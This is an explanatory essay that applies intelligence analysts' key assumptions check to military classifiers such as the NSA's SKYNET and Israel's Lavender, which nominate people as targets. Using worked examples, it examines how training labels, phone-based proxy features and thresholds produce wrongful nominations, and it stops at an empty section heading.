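# Key assumptions checks on AI systems that nominate people and places as military targets

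## What these systems do, and what a key assumptions check is

Armed forces choose many of their targets in advance. Intelligence staff gather information about an enemy, work out which people and places belong to it, and pass names and locations to commanders, who decide what to attack. People used to do all of this by hand, but some forces now give part of the work to a target-nominating classifier. This is a model that scores people, devices or places by how closely they resemble known targets and sends those above a cut-off for human review. The software doesn't fire weapons, and its owners say it doesn't decide what to attack, because an officer has to approve each target.

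The attraction of these systems is speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that a machine had produced 100 targets in one day during the Gaza fighting of May 2021, compared with an earlier pace of 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these are rates of nomination, not of air strikes. The figures appear in reporting on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an Israeli system that nominates buildings. Also in 2021, a senior Israeli officer published a book under a pen name, *The Human-Machine Team*, in which he complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The magazines +972 and Local Call identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, in their investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

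### From collected data to an analyst's screen

Suppose an armed force wants to find the members of an armed group in a village of twelve adults. It cannot question the villagers, but it can collect their phone records. Signals intelligence tracks selectors (identifiers such as phone or SIM numbers) rather than people, so the force starts with twelve numbers, one for each adult.

The force starts with people in a neighbouring town who it already believes are or aren't members of the group. Analysts give the model these people as examples, each with the label "member" or "not a member". A label is the category attached to an example the model learns from. The model's builders then choose the traits it may use, which here are trips out of the village in a month and calls to phone numbers that the force links to the group. Both are proxy features, which are measurable traits that stand in for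 something nobody has observed, in this case membership.

During training, the software looks for the weights on those traits that best separate the labelled members from everyone else. It might settle on four points for each trip and six for each call. Real classifiers weigh dozens or hundreds of features using more complex rules, but they too give a phone a higher score the more its record resembles those of labelled members.

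| Resident | Trips | Calls | Score | Really a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, courier | 14 | 6 | 92 | Yes |
| B, taxi driver | 19 | 1 | 82 | No |
| C, fighter | 9 | 7 | 78 | Yes |
| D, fighter's brother | 5 | 9 | 74 | No |
| E, student | 10 | 2 | 52 | No |
| F, fighter who rarely carries a phone | 4 | 4 | 40 | Yes |
| G to L, six other residents | 1 to 8 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 32 | No |

Someone now sets a threshold, and the system nominates everyone who scores at or above it. With a threshold of 70, it nominates A, B, C and D.

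The table can include its last column only because the village is imaginary. That column makes it possible to calculate figures that a real force has to estimate. Three of the twelve residents belong to the group, so the base rate is 25 per cent. B and D are false positives, people the system nominates although the label does not fit them. Precision is the share of nominations that are correct, here two of four, or 50 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that the system wrongly nominates, here two of nine, or 22 per cent. The system never nominates F, one of the group's three members, so the miss rate is one in three.

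If the scores are to work as percentages, they must also be calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the people who score 80 should be members of the group. The four nominees average 81.5, so about three of them should be members, but only two are. Four people are far too few to show whether the scores are calibrated, but the same gap across four thousand would mean that the scores overstate how likely people are to be members.

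Outsiders who have studied one real system, Israel's Lavender, describe the same sequence. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the lawyer Woodcock and the computer scientist Rehak (2026) describe Lavender as comparing everyone in Gaza with a few confirmed militants. It scores each person's similarity to those militants from 1 to 100, and whoever sets the threshold determines who becomes a target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) also describes Lavender as ranking individuals and flagging those at the top for possible lethal action. Woodcock and Rehak don't claim inside access and draw on journalists' reports.

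### What one file can show

The analyst sees the end of this chain. For the taxi driver, that might be a phone number, a score of 82, a map of nineteen journeys and the record of one call to a known member. An analyst with time can ask for a second source, notice that most of the journeys end at a railway station, and reject the nomination. The Israeli military says that its own analysts must examine every suggestion independently before anyone approves it.

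If the labelled members in the neighbouring town had included fewer couriers, travel would have looked less like a sign of membership, and training might have given one point for each trip instead of four. The taxi driver would then score 25. The courier would drop from 92 to 50, the fighter C from 78 to 51 and the brother from 74 to 59. At a threshold of 70 the system would nominate nobody, and at 50 it would nominate A, C and D. The taxi driver makes the same journeys and the same call in both versions, but he comes to an analyst's attention as a suspect only when each trip is worth four points.

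An analyst who reviews a nomination sees the person's file, but not the labels and threshold that produced the nomination or the error rate of the list. The error rate describes the list as a whole, so B's records cannot show that half of the nominations are wrong. Even a careful review therefore tests only the nomination, and the choices behind it need a separate check.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion piece in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when a system generates targets by the thousand, signing off on each strike reveals very little about who is dying or on what scale. He says the laws of war have the same weakness because they apply to attacks one at a time. Daniel ties this argument to a charge of genocidal intent, but it doesn't depend on that charge and would hold even for a scrupulous force that spent a week on each name.

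A force can estimate its system's precision without a separate exercise by counting how many nominations analysts reject when they review files, and a force that doesn't keep this count is wasting its best evidence. But the count is only as reliable as the reviewers are independent of the model. An analyst who confirms the taxi driver because he travels a lot has used the model's own feature a second time. The count also can't reveal the miss rate, because nobody opens F's file. And if the force has defined "member" loosely, reviewers who apply the same definition will confirm the system's nominations, and the precision will look excellent.

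Examining labels and thresholds, in turn, cannot establish whether the taxi driver carries messages for the group, so someone still has to read his file.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts faced a version of this problem before classifiers were in use. A judgement can rest on unwritten premises that everyone in the office shares. If those premises are wrong, analysts can read each new report carefully and still misinterpret it. In describing the failure over Iraq, the official commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction said analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", a passage quoted in a study of analytic tradecraft by RAND, the American research organisation.

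In a key assumptions check, analysts list everything that must be true for a judgement to hold, then challenge each item. The standard description is in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures that lay out an analyst's reasoning so that others can test it. Some version of the manual existed earlier, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) describes itself as a companion to one from the Sherman Kent School, which trains CIA analysts. The idea is older still. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) recounts that a CIA manager named MacEachin had urged what he called linchpin analysis, which required analysts to spell out the assumptions underlying an argument.

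The method has four steps, which the online guide *Key Assumptions Check* summarises:

1. Put the current line of analysis in writing, where everyone involved can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for that line to be valid.
3. Challenge each one. Why must it be true, and does it hold under all conditions?
4. Cut the list down to the premises that really must be true, and consider what information would overturn them.

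The Primer lists questions to ask in the third step. How confident are the analysts that the assumption is correct, and why? What circumstances or information might undermine it? Is it really a key uncertainty that people have been treating as settled? Could it have been true in the past but less so now? Would the line of analysis change much if the assumption proved wrong? The Primer recommends running the check above all at the start of a project, but also before anyone finalises a judgement and whenever a group has worked on an issue long enough that a fixed view may have formed.

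The Primer's worked example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington-area sniper. The operating assumption was that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. That description contains five claims of very different strength. It was highly likely but not certain that the sniper was male, and likewise that he acted alone. He was likely to be white, but ruling out anyone else carried some risk. Military training was possible, but the evidence was too weak to exclude suspects who lacked it. A credible eyewitness reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs. The actual sniper was a Black man who had an accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice.

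The CIA chose that case knowing how it ended, so it illustrates the technique without testing it. On whether analysts who use such techniques reach more accurate conclusions, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* offers only a preliminary review of a small sample. The van is still a useful example because it worked just as a proxy feature does. Even if the witness had been right, a trait shared by 70,000 vehicles would have narrowed the search very little. Because the witness was wrong, the description of the van also drew attention away from the right car.

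In the village example, the check starts with the written statement "Residents who score 70 or more are members of the armed group." For that to be true, the people in the neighbouring town whom analysts labelled as members must have been members, and must have resembled the members in the village. In this village, travel and phone contact must indicate membership rather than a job or a family tie. There must be a good reason to set the threshold at 70. The force must also know roughly what share of the resulting names is wrong and have good reason to accept it. None of these premises appears on the analyst's screen. The Primer's question about the past is particularly relevant here because if fighting closes the road, everyone's travel changes, and the weights the model learned last year may no longer be valid.

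Some of these premises are hard to recognize as assumptions. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes the definition in American joint doctrine. A fact is something known to be true, such as a verified position of enemy forces, while an assumption is a supposition that planners take as true in the absence of facts. By that standard, many training labels are assumptions. But once a label is stored in a database as the word "member", the software processes it exactly as it would a fact, and the next person to use the data will very often treat it as a fact too.

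### SKYNET and Lavender

Two systems have a public record detailed enough for a key assumptions check. SKYNET was a project of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which presented it internally in June 2012. Its analysts had the selectors of a handful of al-Qaeda couriers and asked whether they could find others that "behave similarly" by scanning mobile-phone records for about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan. They did not use call chaining, the usual practice of tracing who phones whom outward from a known suspect. The evidence is their own leaked slide deck, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). It is strong evidence about the design because the people who built SKYNET were explaining it to colleagues, and it includes test results that they had no obvious reason to invent for outsiders. It contains almost nothing about how the system was used. The analysts called their results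 preliminary and wrote that "much remains" to be done, and nothing in the slides shows that SKYNET's output led to a strike. The deck is also fourteen years old, so it is not reliable evidence of what the NSA does today.

Lavender is an Israeli system that nominates people as targets. The public account of it comes mainly from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 and Local Call for their April 2024 investigation. They said that the system rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked some 37,000 people. They also said that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, officers could adopt its lists without having to check why it had chosen anyone. The Guardian carried the same story, but its report does not corroborate the investigation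 because +972 had shared its accounts with the paper, as Fortune (2024) noted. The Washington Post published a further account in December 2024, based on unnamed officers.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, reproduced in Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It denies using a system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It also denied to +972 that it uses artificial intelligence to incriminate targets, and said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. Earlier, however, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that in December 2023 the military was claiming to use artificial intelligence, in that case the Gospel, to select many of its targets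 in real time.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the military's and the officers' accounts of Lavender are closer than they sound. He argues that both sides roughly agree that the software gathers data and picks out people who fit a description. They disagree about what happened next, and he suspects that the military was describing the written procedure while the officers were describing what was done in practice. A former military lawyer replied that unnamed sources may be biased and that scholars should treat such reporting with extreme caution.

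That caution applies more to some claims than to others. The evidence for the basic design does not come only from the six officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the commander of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that learns from lists of known militants and rates other people by their similarity to them. +972 and Local Call obtained footage and slides of the lecture. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the decisions in the end. He was a serving commander speaking to an audience, though the tool he described was first used in May 2021 and may not have been Lavender. The claim that the officers checked little in October 2023 rests on testimony. There is even less evidence about the exact inputs, which Human Rights Watch warned were not fully accessible to outsiders in a September 2024 analysis cited by *From 50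 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*.

Reporting from 2026 has added more testimony than technical detail. *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice in September, draws on 24 anonymous Israeli insiders. They include officers who describe AI systems for identifying low-ranking Hamas suspects in large numbers, according to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). Fewer than 24 witnesses support any one claim, because they speak to quite different subjects, from target selection to the burning of houses, as the Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* observes. The article adds that the film-makers neither verified the testimony independently nor gave the military a chance to respond before release. Abraham had already reported many of the film's claims in +972 and the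 Guardian.

It remains unclear what has replaced or changed Lavender since the first months of the war. In the introduction to its interview with Woodcock and Rehak, Netzpolitik.org describes the system in the present tense and says that it searches for targets in Lebanon as well as Gaza, but the scoring the two researchers explain is the one familiar from 2024. Even less is public about how newer products elsewhere work. *Stop Saying "AI"* mentions one, Titan, a truck that the American company Palantir equips for AI-supported targeting without a cloud connection. The US Army has received two.

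## Training labels: who was counted as a known militant

A classifier learns who counts as the enemy from the people its builders labelled as members. If the analysts in the village example had also labelled the group's cooks and clerks as members, the software would have learned to find cooks and clerks too, and an officer reading the list would have seen the same word, "member", beside every name.

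Anyone who relies on such labels is assuming four things:

- The positives (the people labelled as members) really are members.
- They are typical of the members the force still wants to find.
- The negatives (the people labelled as non-members) really are not members.
- "Member" means someone the laws of war allow the force to attack, not anyone affiliated with the group.

Each of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a list of commanders may be accurate and still be a poor guide to what a foot soldier's phone records look like.

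### Seven couriers and a keyword search

SKYNET's analysts began with seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. In the slides that The Intercept published, they describe these numbers as ones "that we were provided", so someone else had decided that the users were couriers. The slides contain no evidence for that decision. The seven pairs may also represent fewer than seven people, since one courier may carry two phones.

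Seven examples are very few to learn from, so the analysts looked for more. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in them, discarded any that weren't mobiles and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. But a report about a courier may also contain the number of his brother, his landlord or a man whom investigators have cleared. None of the steps in the slides separates these people from couriers. The travel filter also made the process circular. Because the analysts had used travel to pick the examples, the model was likely to give travel a lot of weight whether or not the people they picked were couriers.

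The analysts had reason to think the extra examples helped. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, the false alarm rate fell from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent. The 500 highest scorers now included 21 selectors that the agency had already "tasked", meaning put under surveillance, compared with five before and fewer than one expected by chance. The scores were certainly not random, but the agency tasks a selector because somebody finds its user interesting, which doesn't mean he is a courier. The Intercept (2015), reporting on the slides, noted that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and one entry that read only "Sikh Extremist". The extra examples also slightly worsened the result on another of the analysts' measures, how near the top of the ranking the known couriers came. With only seven cases to test on, either change could be partly due to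 luck.

### Learning without confirmed civilians

Nobody keeps a list of confirmed non-couriers, so SKYNET's analysts took 100,000 random selectors and wrote, "Assume that random draws of Pakistani selectors are nontargets." Israel may have handled this problem differently. Human Rights Watch examined a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre and concluded that the tool he described uses "positive unlabeled learning". It believes the tool is Lavender or another built on the same technology, but this is an inference.

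In positive-unlabelled learning, the software is given some known positives, here people counted as militants, and many unlabelled people. An unlabelled person may be a civilian or a militant whom nobody has found yet. Human Rights Watch describes the unlabelled data as "negative", which misses this distinction, and the method depends on it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, calls it naive to treat every unlabelled case as negative, but notes that people often do so because it lets them use standard software.

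Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out an alternative. They wanted to find proteins missing from a specialist database, but biologists don't keep lists of proteins that don't belong in it. Their method requires that nobody outside the category gets a label and that every true member has the same chance, c, of getting one. The chance that someone with a given phone record has a label is then c times the chance that he is a member. So the force can train ordinary software on labelled and unlabelled people to estimate the chance that someone has a label, then divide by c to get the chance that he is a member.

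If the force has identified one member in five, c is 0.2, and a record with a 16 per cent chance of carrying a label has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to a member. The force can estimate c by averaging the model's scores for known members it kept out of training. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, Elkan and Noto got 0.1928 from only 20 labelled examples. A force that doesn't know c can still rank people correctly, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order.

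Human Rights Watch's criticism that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is unfair to the method when everyone labelled a militant is one and all militants are equally likely to be labelled, but the testimony about Lavender suggests that neither condition held. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) calls the first condition "no false positive", and it was broken if, as claimed, civil defence workers were labelled as militants. The second condition is doubtful too. A senior officer told +972 and Local Call that "we didn't know who the junior operatives were" because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war, yet most of the people the system marked were junior. If the known militants were mainly those worth tracking in peacetime, a commander was far more likely than a foot soldier to have a label.

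This can rank people in the wrong order. If the force has labelled half of all commanders but only one foot soldier in twenty, a phone record that could belong only to a foot soldier gets a score of 5 per cent. A record with a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a commander and an 80 per cent chance of belonging to a civilian gets 10 per cent. Someone who is probably a civilian therefore ranks above someone who is definitely a fighter, and no single value of c will correct the order.

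The problem is common outside war. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that known positives may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. They found that accounting for this bias improves a classifier even when the labeling process is not fully understood, but the correction requires its own assumptions. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* still describes learning from a biased sample of positives as particularly challenging.

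SKYNET's assumption that randomly chosen selectors did not belong to couriers would probably mislabel few of them. If 5,500 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include about ten, which is too few to distort the training much, although more than the seven known pairs. The same assumption would mislabel far more people in Gaza. If Lavender's peak count of 37,000 militants among 2.3 million residents were right, 100,000 random residents would include about 1,600 militants.

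Analysts cannot tell from such data alone what share of the nominations is wrong. According to Bekker and Davis, they can estimate the miss rate from positive and unlabelled examples if the known positives are a random sample, but to work out precision they also need the base rate. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* likewise corrects test results using the proportion of positives among the unlabelled examples. But SKYNET's known couriers and its random selectors came from separate sources, and Elkan and Noto note that in this situation the base rate cannot be estimated from the data either.

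The choice of non-targets probably mattered more than any couriers hidden among them. In one test the analysts used selectors that had been seen in Pakistan, had never been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. They reported that performance against this group was "much worse". They didn't explain why, but the result shows that measured performance can depend heavily on the comparison group. It is much easier to tell a courier from a phone user who rarely leaves his district than from lorry drivers, traders and reporters, who make up only a small part of a random draw. Nearly every negative label can therefore be correct while the training data contains few examples of the people most easily mistaken for couriers.

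### Civil defence workers among the positives

A source who worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender told +972 and Local Call that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He said the team also used data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The allegation comes from this one anonymous source, who gave no numbers, and the Israeli military rejects the investigation's claims.

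Another officer said that the army at times defined an operative more broadly, and that the machine then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He was explaining what happened when officers lowered the threshold, so he may have meant a lower threshold, which adds weaker matches to the list, rather than new labels, which change what counts as a match.

The data science source was worried that training the system on civil defence workers' communication profiles would make it more likely to pick out, by mistake, civilians who weren't in the training data. An imaginary town of 1,000 adults, 100 of them fighters, shows how this happens. In this example, a person's score is the percentage of people with the same phone pattern whom analysts have labelled as members.

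| Phone pattern | Adults | Fighters | Civil defence workers | Score with correct labels | Score if civil defence workers count as members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular calls to a known fighter | 80 | 72 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Short calls at night, then immediate travel | 50 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 870 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The remaining ten people who take calls at night and set off at once are doctors and electricians.

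The force now runs the model on a city with ten times the population and the same mix of people, using a threshold of 70. With correct labels, the model nominates 800 people, of whom 720 are fighters, so precision is 90 per cent. When the positive labels include civil defence workers, it nominates 1,300 people, of whom 820 are fighters, so precision falls to 63 per cent. The additional 500 people are 100 fighters, 300 civil defence workers and 100 doctors and electricians. No analyst labelled a doctor as a member, but the doctors score 80 because they answer calls at night, as civil defence workers do.

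If the people checking the results also count civil defence workers as members, they will confirm 1,120 of the 1,300 nominations and report a precision of 86 per cent.

Some label error is normal. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and warns that models tested against wrong labels look more accurate than they are. Recent military research on the problem deals with equipment rather than people. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), on identifying individual radio transmitters, says perfectly labelled data is exceedingly difficult to obtain in electronic warfare. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) proposes a way to separate clean labels from doubtful ones while training a model on radar images.

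These methods offer limited reassurance here because SEI-SHIELD mainly tests errors that fall at random across all classes, whereas the alleged error in Lavender's data was concentrated in a few occupations and always ran in the same direction. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) notes that robust models tolerate evenly spread errors, but it cites a drop in accuracy of up to about 20 per cent when errors favour a particular class and a fifth of the labels are wrong. Errors also tend to be more common in hard cases. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) includes a model in which weak radar targets are more likely to be mislabelled, and the same may be true of people on the edge of an armed group.

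A force also cannot leave the search for bad labels to software. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), which deals with medical images, reports that an established method misses many mislabelled examples, particularly when the classifier was itself trained on bad labels. Many such tools look for labels that conflict with the model's predictions. In the imaginary town they would find no conflict, because the civil defence workers are labelled "member" and score 80. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists ambiguous or overlapping class definitions among the causes of label error, and people have to settle those definitions.

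### Affiliation and lawful target status

A source critical of Lavender asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who has left it, is a Hamas operative. For a target list, the laws of war have to determine the answer, even if a political scientist might reasonably call the unpaid helper an operative.

In *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a narrow test for membership of an organised armed group, set out by its legal adviser Melzer. Only people with a "continuous combat function" count as members, meaning those whose lasting role is to take a direct part in the fighting. The test is narrow because membership is often informal or follows family and tribal ties, so a looser test could expose civilians who support a group without fighting for it. Every Casualty's *Combatant status*, a guide for people who record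 war deaths, explains that members lose their protection from direct attack for as long as their membership lasts. A training label therefore needs to record when a person was a member, as well as who they are.

The law can be read in other ways. The ICRC (2008) describes its guidance as an institutional position that does not change binding rules, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts that guidance with the approach in the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. A force may apply a different test, but it should be able to say which test it uses and show that its labels follow it.

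The Israeli military defines its targets fairly narrowly, telling the Guardian that it directs strikes only at "military targets and military operatives". By that standard, labelling a firefighter paid by the Hamas government as a militant is an error. Security staff are harder to label because some may also fight, so each person's label would need its own evidence. Human Rights Watch notes that the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". It warns that training a model on similarly broad definitions would increase the risk to civilians, though it has no evidence that Lavender's builders did so.

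The best-known figure about Lavender has the same ambiguity. Sources told +972 and Local Call that the army approved sweeping use of the system after checking several hundred of its nominations by hand and finding it 90 per cent accurate "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas". Elsewhere, the article treats the other 10 per cent as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so nominating a clerk in one of its ministries could count as correct if the test was affiliation but as an error if the test was military membership.

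### How a red team can test the labels

A red team is a group that challenges its own organisation's judgements. It can begin by asking two reviewers who have not seen the original labels to relabel a sample of files. The team removes the label, the score and any note that reveals them from each file, and gives the reviewers a written legal definition. Suppose the reviewers agree on 160 of 200 files, or 80 per cent. If each labels half of the files "member", they would agree on about half by chance, so they have achieved 60 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance, a figure statisticians call kappa. The team should also check which files the reviewers disagree on. If most concern police and civil defence workers, the definition is at fault, and telling reviewers to be more careful won't help.

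Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers can trust the same bad report, so the team has to trace labels to their sources and record who assigned each one, when, and on what evidence. The case of Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, shows why. SKYNET's analysts presented him as the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, and they listed him on their slide as a "member of Al-Qa'ida", with a terrorist watch-list number. The Intercept inferred from the number that the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored him. The slides contain no evidence for the designation, the NSA declined to explain it, and Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member.

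The system gave Zaidan a high score, and nothing indicates that he was also a training example. But if someone later used the watch list as a source of positive examples, a model would be trained on him as a known militant. A red team with clearance could check his file to see why he was listed. If it was because of his contacts with al-Qaeda leaders, the label and the high score would largely count the same evidence twice.

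For a disputed group, the team can retrain the model without it and count who drops off the list. Removing the 30 civil defence workers from the imaginary town leaves 20 people who take calls at night and set off at once. Ten of them are labelled fighters, so the pattern's score falls from 80 to 50 and all 500 of the additional people in the city drop off. A hundred of the 500 are fighters, and losing them raises the miss rate from 18 to 28 per cent, but keeping the group in the data means nominating 400 people who are not fighters to find those 100. The test shows the force this trade-off but doesn't settle whether the group belonged in the data. It is not known whether Israel ran anything like this test. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model once it was in use.

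### When certain examples are scarce

People who build these systems can reply that few members of secret groups can be identified with certainty. Patrick Ball, a critic of SKYNET and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, agreed in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* that there are very few "known terrorists" on whom to train and test a model. He told SC Magazine that the algorithm was good but that its training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told the magazine that he expected such a tool to advise human analysts, who would make the final decisions.

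Scarcity excuses a small training set, the use of unlabelled people, and rough scores that serve only as leads for an investigator. It doesn't excuse treating a number from a keyword search as equal to a confirmed courier's, because many training methods allow a doubtful label to be given less weight. It also doesn't excuse skipping the tests, since seven labels are far easier to trace than seven thousand. Scarcity can't explain labelling civil defence workers as members either, because they work openly and are easy to identify, and labelling them gives the force no more examples of fighters.

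## Proxy features: phone use, movement and association as signs of membership

Most members of an armed group try not to be noticed, but an intelligence agency can collect millions of phone records that show when a phone connected to each mast and which numbers it exchanged calls with. The NSA acquired such records for SKYNET from Pakistan's major telecom providers, according to a second slide deck that The Intercept published. A classifier using these records can only rely on proxies for membership.

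In the village example, the force can treat the courier's fourteen trips in a month as a sign of membership only if it assumes that the phone is his, that the trips really took place, that members of the group tend to travel this much, and that few other people do. Each assumption can be wrong independently of the others, and an analyst who sees a score of 92 cannot tell which one is wrong.

### The traits these systems count

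SKYNET's analysts measured 80 features of how people used their phones. One of the simplest was the number of different cells (the small areas that phone masts cover) to which each phone had connected. In the slides that The Intercept released, the analysts wrote that couriers travelled more often than typical Pakistani phone users by this measure. The second deck lists many more signs, including taking incoming calls only, swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching off often, staying away overnight and visiting airports. The analysts also asked questions such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival.

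The two decks treat association differently. In the courier experiment, the analysts chose not to trace calls outward from known suspects. In the other deck, they list being "one or two hops" from a suspect as unusual behaviour. One hop means contact with the suspect, and two hops means contact with one of the suspect's contacts. If everyone has 50 regular contacts, two hops can take in 2,500 people. For example, if a shopkeeper has one suspect among his customers, most of his street may be within two hops of that suspect.

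Outsiders know much less about Lavender's features. The examples usually quoted come from *The Human-Machine Team*, whose author Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200. He describes a very similar "target machine" but doesn't name Lavender, and nobody has confirmed that Lavender uses the same signs. His examples are being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. He adds that people choose the features at first and that the machine later finds its own. If Lavender works this way, it may use some features that no person wrote down.

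Each of these signs is plausible. A man who expects to be tracked has good reason to keep changing phones, and one SKYNET slide sketches a courier's route "as described by the targets". The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member* (2015) notes that the CIA used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden's hiding place. But the CIA was following one particular courier, while SKYNET's analysts were looking for strangers who behaved like couriers, which requires the features to be far more reliable.

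### Whose phone it is

A senior officer told +972 and Local Call that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home. Other sources in the same investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, said the system sometimes flagged people who shared an operative's name and nickname.

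Better features wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because the calls and journeys on the phone may really be a militant's but be attributed to the wrong man. An analyst who reviews the phone's history will therefore find it suspicious too. According to the sources, whose account the Israeli military rejects, the only check officers had to make before an attack on a junior suspect was that the target was male, which they could do by listening to his voice. That check would not reveal that the suspect's son or brother was using the phone.

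Such an error led to the death of the wrong man in a well-documented case from Afghanistan, though that case involved phone tracking by analysts and no known classifier. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, investigates an American air strike of 2 September 2010. The intended target was Muhammad Amin, whom US forces believed to be the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of Takhar province. The strike instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was campaigning in a parliamentary election.

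Emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes at length Clark's account of the analysts' reasoning. Information from a detainee led them to Amin, and they mapped a network by monitoring phones. One of the numbers Amin called was in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that someone had passed that SIM card to Amin and that he had begun calling himself Zabet Amanullah. They never looked into the life of the real Amanullah, a prominent local figure. Amin later told another researcher that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike.

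The Special Forces unit insisted that its technical evidence was irrefutable. When Clark pressed its officers about the dead man, they said they had been targeting the telephones, not tracking a name. When she published, the military still maintained that the two names belonged to one man. Clark, who had interviewed officers from the unit, survivors and Afghan officials, found the evidence against this overwhelming. She blamed the reliance on phone monitoring with almost no human intelligence to check it.

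A former drone operator described the same habit to The Intercept (2014): "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones". Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data* quotes a passage saying that some targets took advantage of this by mixing up their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and each leaving with a different one. However, his testimony is about finding people already on a list, and Just Security cautioned readers not to take the report as an account of how the NSA uses metadata to decide who is a combatant. Wrongly assuming who is carrying a phone is a problem for both tasks, but it affects more people when a classifier is used, because the classifier attaches a name to every phone that scores highly, not only to those of a few wanted men.

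### What the phone recorded

Location records may be wrong even when a phone is matched to the right person. A phone on the border between two cells can switch between them while its owner sits at home, so a count of cells may register travel that never happened. Human Rights Watch says that locating a phone from nearby masts is too imprecise to show exactly where its owner is. The problem grew worse in Gaza after October 2023, because Israel cut the power lines, the only power station ran out of fuel and bombing damaged the phone network. Under those conditions, a model that, like SKYNET, used frequent switching off as a feature could count a flat battery as a sign that the owner was trying to hide.

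People make similar errors when they interpret what they see as signs of membership. Before an attack in Uruzgan province in 2010, the American crew of a Predator drone watched three vehicles for about three hours. The crew took cylindrical objects for rifles, called adolescents "military-aged males" and treated prayer as a sign of the Taliban, according to *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), a post on the scholar's blog Geographical Imaginations that draws on the military's investigation. The attack killed at least 23 people, and the crew then recognised them as civilians. If someone had entered "three vehicles, rifles, military-aged males" in a database, a classifier could not have recovered what the camera had shown from that entry.

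### Why a reporter resembles a courier

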